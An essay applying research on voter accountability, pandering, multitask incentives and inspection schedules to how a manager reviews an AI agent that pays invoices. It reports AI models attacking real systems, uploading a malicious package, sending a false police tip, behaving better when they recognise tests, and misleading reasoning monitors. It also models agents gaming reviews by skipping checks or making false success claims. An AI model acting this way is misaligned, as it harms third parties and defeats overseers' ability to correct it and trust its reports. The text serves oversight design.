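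Voters told Lenz and his co-author Andrew Healy that they gave all four years of a president's term roughly equal weight, with slightly more for the recent ones. Healy and Lenz then ran more than two dozen studies, including experiments in which participants saw graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and rated the term as a whole. Participants gave the final year heavy weight, but this bias disappeared when they were shown total growth over the term. *Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) concludes that voters want to judge cumulative growth but don't have the figure, so they unknowingly use recent growth instead.

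Lenz found a similar pattern in a 2012 YouGov poll, which asked people to rate the economy on a four-point scale, both for the whole period since 2008 and for each year. A rating one point higher for the economy "these days" went with a rating 0.44 points higher for the whole period, compared with 0.15 points for 2011. Lenz notes that respondents may have taken "these days" to cover much of the term, and that the correlation could have other causes.

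An experimental game removes most of those doubts. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (Huber, Hill and Lenz, 2012), a simulated official paid participants over a series of rounds, and participants then chose whether to keep the official or take a new one. The researchers told them to weigh all the rounds equally and gave them a financial reason to do so. Participants who learned of the choice only shortly before making it still gave too much weight to recent payments. An unrelated lottery also affected their decisions, as did rhetoric that drew attention to recent results.

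A finance manager who works from memory could easily make the same mistake. If she weighed the months of a term the way poll respondents weighed years, a skipped check in the first month would affect renewal about a third as much as one in the last. An AI agent that noticed this would have a reason to be careful only near the end. This problem depends on when inspections take place. Software can easily copy the remedy that worked for voters by adding up skipped checks and mistaken payments for all 90 days and putting the totals at the top of her report.

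### Blame for events that nobody controls

In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels estimated in *Blind Retrospection* (2002) that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They took this as evidence that voters punish officials for hardship without asking whether officials caused it.

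Fowler and Hall (2018) tested the claim more widely in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* They compared every recorded fatal shark attack in the United States with county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The estimate for New Jersey also became smaller and less certain when they changed the statistical specification. Achen and Bartels defended their result in a published reply, but one election in one state is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Hart and Matthews (2023) also give some reason to doubt the claim, since they observed a clear bias toward recent events across eleven experiments but little support for "blind retrospection".

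Even if voters did react to disasters, they might have good reasons. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) that events outside an official's control can change what voters are able to learn about the official. A flood, for instance, shows whether a mayor maintained the levees. In the invoice example, an outage on day 40 shows whether the AI agent reports the missing record, waits, or pays anyway. Since AI agents take more shortcuts when the official procedure is blocked, the manager should pay more attention to the days of an outage than to ordinary days. She should judge the agent only by its response, not by the outage itself.

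A manager reviewing an agent's record has to know who controls what. Voters often don't know this about their officials. *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Political Influence* (Caplan, Crampton and colleagues, 2013) compares the public's views with those of political experts on how much various officials influence various outcomes. It finds frequent and large biases in the public's answers, mostly toward overestimating influence. A manager with a complete log is in a better position, since she can trace a late payment to the step that delayed it and see whether the agent, the clerk or the bank was responsible for that step.

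### Whether evidence of misconduct changes the decision

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used Brazil's audits of municipalities to measure what happens when voters receive reliable evidence. From 2003, the federal government chose the municipalities by public lottery and published the findings. Some reports appeared before the local elections of October 2004 and others afterwards. Ferraz and Finan compared mayors from these two groups who had similar amounts of reported corruption.

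Publishing an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points, a relative drop of about 17 percent, if auditors had reported two violations. The drop was about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news. Mayors with clean audits gained from publication in places with local radio. Publication therefore widened the gap between qH and qL from both sides, but not by much.

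Later experiments found even less. In the first Metaketa project, separate research teams planned seven similar randomized trials in six countries and agreed to pool the results. Each team gave randomly chosen voters information about an incumbent's performance before an election, and recorded what voters had expected so that it could separate good news from bad. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning et al., 2019) reports that neither kind of news had a detectable average effect on votes. The teams had registered the pooled analysis before they saw the data, so they could not have picked the comparison that suited them.

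The Brazilian trial in that project contrasts sharply with the 2004 election. Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019), in *Norms versus Action*, gave voters in the state of Pernambuco flyers showing whether government auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. The flyers did not change votes, yet when asked about a hypothetical mayor with rejected accounts, people in the same state said they would punish him severely.

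Publicity may explain part of the difference. Unlike a flyer, which reaches one household, radio reaches a whole town at once and gives the mayor's opponents something to campaign on. The federal audits may also have exposed worse conduct than the information in a typical Metaketa trial did. Either way, voters who received good evidence and disapproved of what it showed often voted as they would have without it.

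A finance manager can fail in the same way, even though she does not need to coordinate with thousands of other people. An auditor might tell her that the AI agent skipped 300 checks, and she might still renew the agent because the year-end accounts are due. The audit's accuracy would then not increase qH − qL. The company can use her past decisions to estimate qL without looking at any invoices if, for example, she has renewed every agent after every review for three years.

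### When a better-informed reviewer is worse off

Reviewers who know more and reason better may not get better results if the agents they review adapt to them. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita 2014) shows that more information or rationality reliably helps voters only if officials' behavior stays the same. When officials adapt to what voters know and how they decide, either change can leave voters better or worse off.

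In the two-term example with full mimicking, all 100 AI agents are careful in the first term and 50 are careful in the second, as long as the manager is committed to deciding by the record.

Now suppose the reviewer has a perfect test of whether an agent is conscientious, and uses only that test to decide whether to keep the agent. An opportunistic agent will be removed however it behaves, so it is careless from the start.

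| What the manager relies on | Careful agents in term 1 | Careful agents in term 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The record of conduct | 100 | 50 |
| A perfect test of type | 50 | 75 |

She now selects much better but gets less careful work overall. The test benefits her only if the second term matters more than twice as much as the first. The harm arises because she learns the agent's type in a way that its conduct cannot affect. Learning more about its conduct would lower qL and strengthen discipline in this example, but it can also encourage an agent to do whatever looks good to the reviewer.

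Better reasoning by the manager can also backfire. A forward-looking manager renews an AI agent that fails its third review after passing the first two. A manager who dismisses it in anger makes a slightly worse choice for the next term, but opportunistic agents that expect her to do so have a reason to stay careful.

So evidence that voters judge badly doesn't by itself show that elections work badly. But this argument holds only if the agent adapts to its reviewer. If an AI agent gives no weight to being renewed, it behaves the same way whatever the manager knows, so she has no reason to turn down a good test.

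### What a reviewer can do with a complete log

Voters mostly see a governor's results, while the manager can have a record of every document the AI agent opened and every payment it made. She can also restart the agent from a moment in the log, change the circumstances, and see what it does, which no voter can do with a governor.

Anthropic used this method in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the runs. The model may therefore have stopped by luck the first time, even though its behavior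 looks reassuring on the record alone.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it correctly recognized as real, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often in reruns that included clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Its conduct depended partly on missing information that the people running a future task could supply.

The same method would help the finance manager with rare acts. She can take a bad payment, run the agent fifty times from just before it, with the real bank disconnected, and estimate how often the agent makes that mistake. However, she can only do this for bad payments she has already found.

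Anthropic's search shows how hard it can be to find all the relevant transcripts. The company first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts that it thought might involve internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. One of them contained an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years.

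The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for months in logs the company already had, because its first search did not cover them. A complete log removes the need for sampling only if reviewers search all of it for the right thing.

### Harm that comes to light after the decision

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website that passes information to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information about the case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic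 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on September 28, 72 days after its model sent it to Philadelphia police, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached the center that vets such information, so it did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes it alongside other kinds of unintended action, including exploiting software flaws and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

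The spam filter that limited the damage also made the false tip harder to notice. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, so no complaint could have reached a reviewer. A reviewer who compared the log with the list of prohibited actions might also have found no clear breach, because the list did not mention forms. If Anthropic had held a renewal review at the end of August, the tip would have been in the record but probably would not have affected the decision.

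Some harm from mishandled invoices appears late even when everyone is paying attention. A supplier may notice a missing payment only when it closes its annual accounts. If half of the problems that would make an agent fail its review are discovered after day 90, discipline weakens as much as it would if the manager kept half of the agents that failed.

A reviewer could count problems discovered after one review against the agent at the next. That restores some of the agent's incentive to avoid such problems, but the penalty comes a term later and so influences the agent less. A longer term would allow more problems to appear before the review, but a bad agent would also have longer to cause them.

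### Tests that the agent recognizes

The manager may want to supplement the log with invented invoices whose faults she already knows. However, the agent may detect that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Developers now often report signs of this in the system cards for new models, because a model that behaves better under test will look better in the results than it does in ordinary use.

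Suppose the reviewer plants ten invoices and allows no faults. A careless agent that treats them like any others passes with probability 0.35. If it recognizes half of them and handles those carefully, it passes with probability 0.57, and the limit on effort falls from 5.0 to 3.0. A record of real work is less vulnerable to an agent recognizing the test, so there is reason to review past conduct as well as test. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the four incidents, and says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

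Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a test. In the most serious of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the recreation, so it is hard to estimate from their results how often they would do so on real systems.

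An agent's own explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic itself accepted, in its first report in July, that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have relied only on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the conduct to recklessness and biased reasoning.

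Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The manager could likewise have someone judge the AI agent's payments and documents before reading its reasons for them. Waldron's duty to give an account remains useful, but the manager should treat the account as a claim to check.

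### A reviewer less capable than the agent

Even a reviewer with unlimited time may be unable to tell good work from bad. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of delegation assume the two parties have roughly equal understanding. Legislatures can delegate to central banks because they can monitor the banks, assess their performance and take the authority back. An agent far more capable than its principal may understand the principal better than the principal understands the agent.

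Rost is concerned with a hypothetical superintelligence that holds governing authority. For more ordinary work, such as paying invoices, a reviewer can often judge an agent's decisions without understanding its reasoning. Rost cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that people can reasonably follow an authority whose reasoning they cannot understand, provided they can assess its track record. The finance manager does not need to know how the AI agent spotted a forged letterhead, because she can phone the supplier and ask whether it sent the invoice.

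This works when results are easier to check than to produce. It would work less well if the company asked the agent to design a tax structure that the authorities might challenge six years later. Rost also warns that safeguards that look independent can fail together because they depend on the same capacity for oversight. A duty to explain, a penalty for poor work and a power to shut the agent down all require someone who can recognize poor work. If nobody can, qH equals qL, and raising the value of renewal has no effect.

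The company could use a second AI model as the reviewer, as Anthropic did with its 9.2 million transcripts. The second model can keep up with the volume and may match the agent's ability, but it may also miss the same things the agent misses, especially if both come from the same developer. If neither model can recognize a certain kind of forgery, the review will pass every forgery of that kind.

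The manager can measure part of this problem by having a clerk check a random sample of invoices by telephone, regardless of what the reviewing model concluded about them. If the clerk finds ten bad invoices and the model had flagged six of them, the model probably misses about four in ten, though ten cases give only a rough estimate. For work that no clerk can check either, the manager has no such estimate, and the company has to decide how much authority to give an agent without knowing how much the model misses.

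## Conduct aimed at satisfying the reviewer

Under the discipline condition, c ≤ δV(qH − qL), a higher value of renewal improves an agent's conduct only if good conduct makes renewal more likely. If the reviewer is wrong about what good conduct looks like, bad conduct can be more likely to lead to renewal. Then qH − qL is negative, and an agent that strongly wants to be renewed behaves worse than one that doesn't care, even if both would have behaved well without a review.

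### Choosing the popular action

An official panders when she chooses an action because voters believe it is right, although she knows it is wrong. Maskin and Tirole model this as a choice between two actions, one of which voters consider more likely to be right. The official knows which one is right. She probably shares the voters' aims, but they can't be sure. An official with the opposite aims prefers whichever action is wrong for the voters.

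Suppose the popular action is right with probability 0.6, and the official shares the voters' aims with probability 0.8. If officials did what they preferred, voters who saw the popular action would raise their estimate that the official shares their aims from 0.8 to 0.86, and voters who saw the unpopular action would lower it to 0.73. They would therefore re-elect only officials who chose the popular action. An official who cares enough about staying in office expects this and chooses the popular action whatever she knows, so voters learn nothing about her from her choice.

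Whether an official panders depends on f, the chance that voters find out before the election whether her action was right, and on r, the value to her of another term divided by the value of getting her way now. Suppose she shares the voters' aims and knows that the popular action is wrong. If she takes it anyway, she wins re-election unless voters find out, so her chance is 1 − f. If she takes the right action, she wins only if they find out, so her chance is f. Pandering therefore gains her r(1 − 2f) and loses her 1, the value of getting her way now, so all officials may pander if r(1 − 2f) is at least 1. When r is 2, that means f is at most 0.25. If rf is at least 1, there is an equilibrium in which even officials with the opposite aims do the right thing, because they are too likely to be found out otherwise.

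The table shows the expected number of right decisions under different arrangements, using the same probabilities.

| Who decides | Term 1 | Term 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voters themselves | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| An official whom voters cannot remove | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| An elected official, r = 0.5, f = 0 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.63 |
| An elected official, r = 2, f = 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
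| An elected official, r = 2, f = 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| An elected official, r = 2, f = 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |

If voters learn nothing about the result before they vote, an election makes things worse when the official badly wants to stay in office and slightly better when she doesn't. If voters usually learn the result in time, a strong wish to stay produces the best outcome in the table. A very strong wish can support either pandering or doing the right thing. For example, with r at 10 and f at 0.3, all officials pander in one equilibrium and all do the right thing in another.

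An AI agent could face the same choice over an invoice from a supplier the company has used for years. The finance manager believes such invoices are genuine, but the agent notices signs of forgery. If it holds the payment, the supplier will complain to her about the delay before day 90. If it pays, the forgery may go undiscovered until the supplier closes its annual accounts. An agent that wants to be renewed has a reason to pay, although it would have held the payment if nobody were reviewing it.

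### When an unaccountable official does better

Maskin and Tirole conclude that a decision is best left to an official whom voters cannot remove when voters know little about which action is right, finding out takes a lot of effort, and the results appear slowly. They suggest giving technical decisions to judges or appointed bureaucrats.

The effort of investigating matters because an official who will choose the popular action anyway has no reason to make it. Suppose that taking the right action is worth 10 units of effort to an official who shares the voters' aims. The popular action is wrong with probability 0.4, and she will choose it unless she learns that it is wrong. A judge who doesn't face re-election would put up to 4 units of effort into finding out. An elected official who values another term at 5 units would put in only up to 2, because acting on bad news would lose her the office.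 If she valued another term at 10 or more, she would make no effort. Similarly, an AI agent that expects its reviewer to object if it holds a payment has little reason to open the delivery record.

Two of their other conclusions limit the case for unaccountable officials. The most important decisions should go to elected officials, since an official deciding whether to go to war may care more about the decision than about her next term. Unaccountable officials should also have less discretion than elected ones. In a company, this could mean that the manager ignores held payments when deciding on renewal but sets a narrow rule for which payments the agent may hold.

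The evidence that people pander is mixed. Maskin and Tirole cite a finding that workers file more employment-discrimination charges in US states where judges face re-election, which the researchers who reported it attributed to the judges' incentives. In Woon's (2014) *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, laboratory participants played a version of Maskin and Tirole's game in which re-election was worth more to politicians than getting the policy they wanted. Voters re-elected politicians who made popular choices more often, as the theory predicts, but they also favored incumbents in general, which weakened the incentive to pander. Most politicians followed their own policy interests and earned less as a result, while a few exploited the voters. Only half of the voters were willing to give up the power to punish politicians, even though doing so would generally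 have led to better decisions.

US presidents seem to consider their electoral prospects when deciding whether to take unpopular positions. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* describes research by Canes-Wrone and Shotts, who found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take such positions. This makes sense if one decision rarely changes the result for a president who is far ahead or far behind. By that reasoning, a manager should worry most about pandering by an AI agent whose renewal is in doubt.

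### Over-accountability

*Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) describes a wider class of problems that includes pandering. An agent is over-accountable when the prospect of reward or dismissal makes it less likely to act in the principal's interest. This can happen even when both sides are rational, because the principal rewards actions that good agents take more often than bad ones, and those actions may not be right in a particular case.

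In the first example, a US transportation secretary decides whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars. The requirement is equally likely to be right or wrong, and only the secretary knows which. She is equally likely to be public-spirited or influenced by the car industry, and a secretary influenced by the industry never imposes the requirement. If public-spirited secretaries always did the right thing, the decision would be right 75 percent of the time. But a president who saw no requirement would then think there was only a one-third chance that the secretary was public-spirited. A public-spirited secretary who wants to keep her job therefore imposes the requirement even when it is wrong, and the decision is right only 50 percent of the time.

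If a manager fears that AI agents pay whatever suppliers ask, a blocked invoice would reassure her. This would give a careful agent a reason to block genuine invoices.

The desire to look competent has a similar effect. Gersen and Stephenson illustrate this with an example based on a 2001 model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts. Regulation is the right policy 60 percent of the time. Expert politicians always know the right policy, while ordinary ones judge correctly 75 percent of the time. If everyone followed their own judgment, experts would regulate 60 percent of the time and ordinary politicians 55 percent. Voters would therefore put the chance that a politician is an expert at 52 percent if she regulated and 47 percent if she didn't. That small difference can lead an ordinary politician to regulate when she thinks it is wrong, even though that judgment would be right two times in three.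 The more often ordinary politicians do this, the harder it is for voters to tell them from experts.

Agents may also act boldly to look expert, or stick to a policy after new evidence counts against it. An AI agent that has approved a supplier for two months might keep doing so after finding a forged invoice, because stopping would draw attention to the earlier payments.

### Remedies and their side effects

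One remedy is to weaken accountability, for example by lengthening terms or giving some decisions to a court. Another is to change what the principal sees. Gersen and Stephenson distinguish transparency of decisions from transparency of outcomes. When a principal can see what an agent chose but not whether it worked, the agent has more incentive to choose what looks good. Better information about outcomes usually reduces that incentive, unless it covers only the short term.

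This complicates the case for a complete log. The manager can see every held payment in the log, but she may not be able to tell which of those invoices were forged. She could keep the log for investigating problems and base renewal on a sample of invoices that a clerk has confirmed with suppliers. She still needs the log to find out whether the agent opened the delivery records, so hiding it from her altogether would be a mistake.

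A second opinion can help too. If an independent overseer says whether a decision was right, the agent gains more by being right and less by looking right. Giving the overseer a veto can stop bad decisions, but it has two side effects:

- The overseer may defer. Suppose a president's decision is right with probability 0.8 and a court's own judgment is right with probability 0.6. When the court disagrees, the president is still right with probability 0.73, so a sensible court upholds the decision. Its approval then tells voters nothing.
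- The agent may take more risks with popular but unwise decisions, because it expects the overseer to block them. An AI agent could pass doubtful invoices to a clerk with a recommendation to pay, and rely on the clerk to catch the forgeries.

An overseer who wants to be renewed has a further reason to agree with the official. In another of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, an official and an overseer are each good with probability 0.7. Good types are always right, and bad types are right 60 percent of the time. If the two disagree, the probability that each is good falls to about 0.40. If they agree, it rises to about 0.78. A company that uses a second AI model as the reviewer should therefore avoid making that model's renewal depend on how convincing its verdicts look. Maskin and Tirole similarly suggest that monitors of elected officials are usually unaccountable themselves because a monitor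 who had to please the public might also pander.

### Work that the manager does not measure

An AI agent can perform badly even when its manager measures something she wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes an agent whose tasks compete for its attention, so that rewarding one draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality or wear out the machines.

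Suppose a company's finance manager renews an AI agent if it pays at least 98 percent of invoices on time. Of the 3,000 invoices in a term, 30 are forged, and each forged invoice the agent pays costs the company $2,000. If the agent checks the delivery records, it catches 27 of the forgeries, but it also delays 150 payments while it waits for missing records, and each delay costs $20.

| | Agent opens records | Agent skips records |
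|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid on time | 95% | 100% |
| Loss from late payments | $3,000 | $0 |
| Loss from forgeries | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Result of the review | Replaced | Renewed |

Here qH is 0 and qL is 1. An agent that doesn't care about renewal might open the records out of habit, but one that cares enough will skip them. A more accurate measure of punctuality would not help. The manager also can't solve the problem just by adding the number of forgeries caught to the review, because an agent that reports none may have had honest suppliers or may not have looked.

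Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when the principal can measure part of the work well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it. For the manager, this would mean giving punctuality little or no weight in the renewal decision. The approach suits an AI agent that is reasonably diligent without a reward, but it gives an opportunistic agent no reason to do either task.

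She could restrict the agent instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for rewards, especially where performance is hard to measure. Software could block a payment until the agent has opened the delivery record, although it could not make the agent read the record properly.

The third option is to divide the work. In their model, the principal should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two are equally able, and should reward the first more strongly. A company can do this easily with AI agents. One agent could check invoices for fraud, with no target for speed, and another could pay the approved invoices promptly. The company should start timing the payment agent only after approval, because otherwise that agent will have a reason to press the other to hurry.

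### How many checks are enough

If an AI agent reports on its own work, the manager can check each report in several ways. Su derives a limit on how much an agent can gain from false claims of success. If K independent checks each detect a false claim with probability s, the claim passes all of them with probability (1 − s)^K. If the agent gains nothing from a detected false claim, at most that share of all claims can be both false and profitable.

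The result depends on the checks being independent. Suppose each check still catches half of all false claims, but 40 percent of false claims concern forged delivery records that none of the checks can detect. Each check then catches five in six of the remaining false claims.

| Number of checks, each catching half | False claims that pass, independent checks | False claims that pass, shared blind spot |
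|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40.3% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 40.0% |

A fourth check halves the number of false claims that pass if the checks are independent, but does almost nothing if they share a blind spot. An agent that discovers that every check misses forged delivery records can also confine its false claims to those records, and all of them will pass. Su acknowledges that the bound may fail if an agent can influence which check it faces, and recommends reporting where the checks are not independent. Four language models reading the same log are likely to share more blind spots than checks that use a bank statement, a stock count and a telephone call to the supplier.

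Even when the checks are independent, the bound is easy to misread because it limits undetected false claims as a share of all claims, not of accepted claims. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, half of them false, and one check catches half of the false ones. The 25 false claims that pass are 25 percent of all claims, well within the limit of 50 percent. But the manager accepts only 75 claims, so a third of those she accepts are false.

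More checks also reduce the penalty needed to deter false claims. With one check that catches half of false claims, the penalty for getting caught has to be at least as large as the gain from succeeding. With four independent checks that each catch half, a false claim succeeds once in 16 attempts on average, so a penalty one fifteenth as large as the gain is enough. But no penalty deters false claims that the checks cannot detect.

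### Whether language models try to satisfy the grader

Su's experiment with messages about bonuses and continued employment also recorded whether each model claimed to have succeeded. Only one claim of success was false, and it came in a run with the message. This result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about whether the prospect of review leads to false claims, because the models failed only 14 tasks and so had few opportunities to claim success falsely. The tasks were also short, and a program checked every answer. Su expects false claims to matter more in longer assignments where an agent controls its own reporting.

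Training can produce similar conduct without any prospect of review. Malenfant's optimized instructions, for example, almost eliminated safety queries because the score did not depend on them. Su also cites evidence from training production models that reward hacking (raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure) in one training environment can lead to wider misconduct.

To find the cause, the finance manager could compare two groups of copies, as in the test for a retiring agent, but tell only one group that punctuality will decide its renewal. If only that group skips delivery records, she should change the terms of the review. If both groups skip them equally often, new terms are unlikely to help, and she should check the agent's other instructions or ask the vendor what the agent's training rewarded.

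## Fixed dates or random checks

The discipline condition, c ≤ δV(qH − qL), models a term as one decision, with one weight, δ, on what comes after the term. But an AI agent that pays invoices decides many times a day whether to open a delivery record, and the review is 90 days away when the term begins and one day away when it ends. If the agent gives less weight to distant consequences, it has less reason to be careful on day 2 than on day 89. It may then engage in window dressing, concentrating its effort just before an expected inspection. A finance manager who checks at random gives the agent no date to prepare for, but has less control over when she learns how it is doing.

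### How much the next review counts on each day

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, and a change in quality usually lasts for a while. Customers cannot see quality, so the firm earns in proportion to its reputation, which is the probability customers assign to its quality being high. An inspection reveals the firm's quality to everyone. A regulator pays for each inspection and commits to a schedule in advance.

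Effort today benefits the firm only if it still shows at the next inspection. Full effort is therefore worthwhile on day t when

E[e^(−ρ(T − t))] ≥ w.

Here T is the day of the next inspection, and E is the average over the possible days. The rate ρ (rho) is the rate at which the firm discounts the future plus the rate at which the effects of its effort fade. The left-hand side is the weight of the next inspection, which is 1 if it is about to happen and close to 0 if it is far away. The threshold w is higher when effort is more burdensome.

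Suppose a skipped check stays visible in the invoice agent's log until the next review, and the agent discounts the future by 1 percent a day, so ρ is 0.01. Just after a fixed 90-day review, the next review has a weight of e^(−0.9), or 0.41, which rises to 1 by day 90. If the manager instead has a 1 in 90 chance of reviewing the log each day, the next review is always 90 days away on average, and its weight stays at 0.53. This is higher than 0.41, even though the average wait is the same, because an early review gains more weight than a late one loses.

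If careful work requires a weight of 0.5, the agent is careless for about the first 21 days of every fixed term and always careful under random checks. To keep it careful all the time, the manager would need either a fixed review every 69 days (5.3 a year) or a random check every 100 days on average (3.7 a year).

But random checks are not always better. They spread the incentive evenly without adding to it, and the fixed schedule has the higher average weight over a whole term, 0.66. If careful work requires a weight above 0.53, only the fixed schedule produces any.

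| Weight needed for careful work | Careful days with a review every 90 days | Careful days with random checks averaging every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | All | All |
| 0.5 | Last 69 of 90 | All |
| 0.6 | Last 51 of 90 | None |
| 0.8 | Last 22 of 90 | None |

Varas and colleagues leave out the lower rows because they consider only schedules that keep the firm at full effort. They note that Lazear found in a simpler 2006 model that predictable monitoring is best when monitoring is very costly, and random monitoring is best otherwise. A manager who can make only a few checks may similarly do better to announce them and get careful work for part of the term.

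### When the manager also wants information

The manager may also want to know how good the agent is, to set its payment limit or choose a replacement. In the model, fixed dates are better for this purpose, because a regulator who has just inspected a firm knows its quality and would learn almost nothing new by inspecting it again right away.

Suppose a firm making full effort has high quality 80 percent of the time in the long run, and chance events redraw its quality every 100 days on average. If an inspector finds high quality, the probability that the firm still has it is 0.98 after ten days and 0.88 after 90 days. Fixed dates can be spaced to avoid two problems with random checks, which sometimes come after ten days, when there is little to learn, and sometimes after 300 days, when the last result has long been out of date.

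A regulator may inspect to gain information, which corresponds roughly to selection, or to motivate effort, which corresponds roughly to discipline. Varas and colleagues prove that fixed dates are best when information is the main concern, and that random checks with a constant daily probability are best when effort is. When both matter, the best schedule may be a mixture. After each inspection, the regulator waits for an interval and then inspects with some probability. If it does not inspect then, the next inspection comes at a random time.

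Their formulas give the following schedules for an AI agent that needs a weight of 0.5 and discounts by 1 percent a day. Each schedule keeps the agent careful at all times.

| Days without any check | Chance of a check when they end | Daily chance after that | Average days between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1% | 100 |
| 30 | 35% | 1% | 95 |
| 60 | 82% | 1% | 78 |
| 69 | 100% | Not needed | 69 |

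The 30-day interval looks attractive because the manager never wastes a check on an agent she has just reviewed, and she needs only about 5 percent more checks than with a purely random schedule. The agent stays careful during the interval because a check is fairly likely on day 30.

A regulator with many firms can run such a schedule with two lists. It puts recently inspected firms on the first list and does not inspect them again until their interval ends. It then either inspects each firm or moves it to the second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random. The interval can also depend on the last result. English schools judged inadequate were next inspected after two years, and outstanding schools after five. In the model, this difference makes sense if information about firms that are doing badly is more valuable.

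Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because a regulator that inspects often to gather information never leaves the firm waiting long for the next inspection. Random checks work better when inspections are expensive and effort is burdensome for the firm. They also work better when the effects of effort fade quickly, because a firm that knew the inspection date could improve its result by working hard just before it.

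A bad inspection result in this model lowers the firm's reputation but never closes the firm. The model therefore describes a manager who adjusts an AI agent's payment limit better than one who dismisses the agent. Varas and colleagues expect that adding fines would shift the best schedule toward fixed dates, because the inspection intervals that are best for gathering information would more often be short enough to motivate effort too. Dismissal might have the same effect if the agent gives it enough weight.

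### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The best schedule also depends on the kind of work. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, describe a result by Ball and Knoepfle for a principal who wants only effort and can commit to an inspection schedule. Random inspections are best when the agent has to avoid a breakdown, and fixed ones are best when it has to achieve a breakthrough. The best schedules differ because either event can end the job before the inspection.

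Preventing forged payments is work of the first kind. If each day of careless work carries a 2 percent chance of a loss so large that the company ends the arrangement, a careless agent has only a 17 percent chance of lasting until a fixed review on day 90, so the review does little to deter carelessness. With random checks that average one every 90 days, there is a 36 percent chance that a check comes before such a loss. If a check always detects carelessness, the careless agent keeps its job for an average of 42 days under the fixed schedule and 32 under the random one.

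Now suppose the company asks an AI agent to find a cheaper way to ship its goods, and the job ends when the agent succeeds. Careful work has a 2 percent chance of succeeding each day, and careless work never succeeds. A careless agent will always face a check under either schedule, after 90 days on average, so both schedules deter it about equally if it does not discount the future. A careful agent has usually finished by day 90, so the manager has to carry out the fixed review only 17 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the first random check.

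### Keeping to a random schedule

A promise of random checks is easy to break. A manager who believes her AI agent is careful expects to find nothing, so each check seems a waste of time. The agent cannot tell whether she skipped a check or none was due.

Achim and Knoepfle show that a principal who cannot commit to random inspections gains nothing from randomizing. With fixed dates, the agent would notice a missed inspection at once and stop making an effort. That would hurt the principal, so she keeps inspecting. If she could commit, she could get the same compliance with fewer inspections by randomizing them.

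The agent in their model also reports its own lapses, and it pays a smaller fine if it reports them early. Otherwise it might hide a lapse and hope to fix it before the next inspection. A finance manager could similarly count a skipped check less heavily if the AI agent reports it on the same day.

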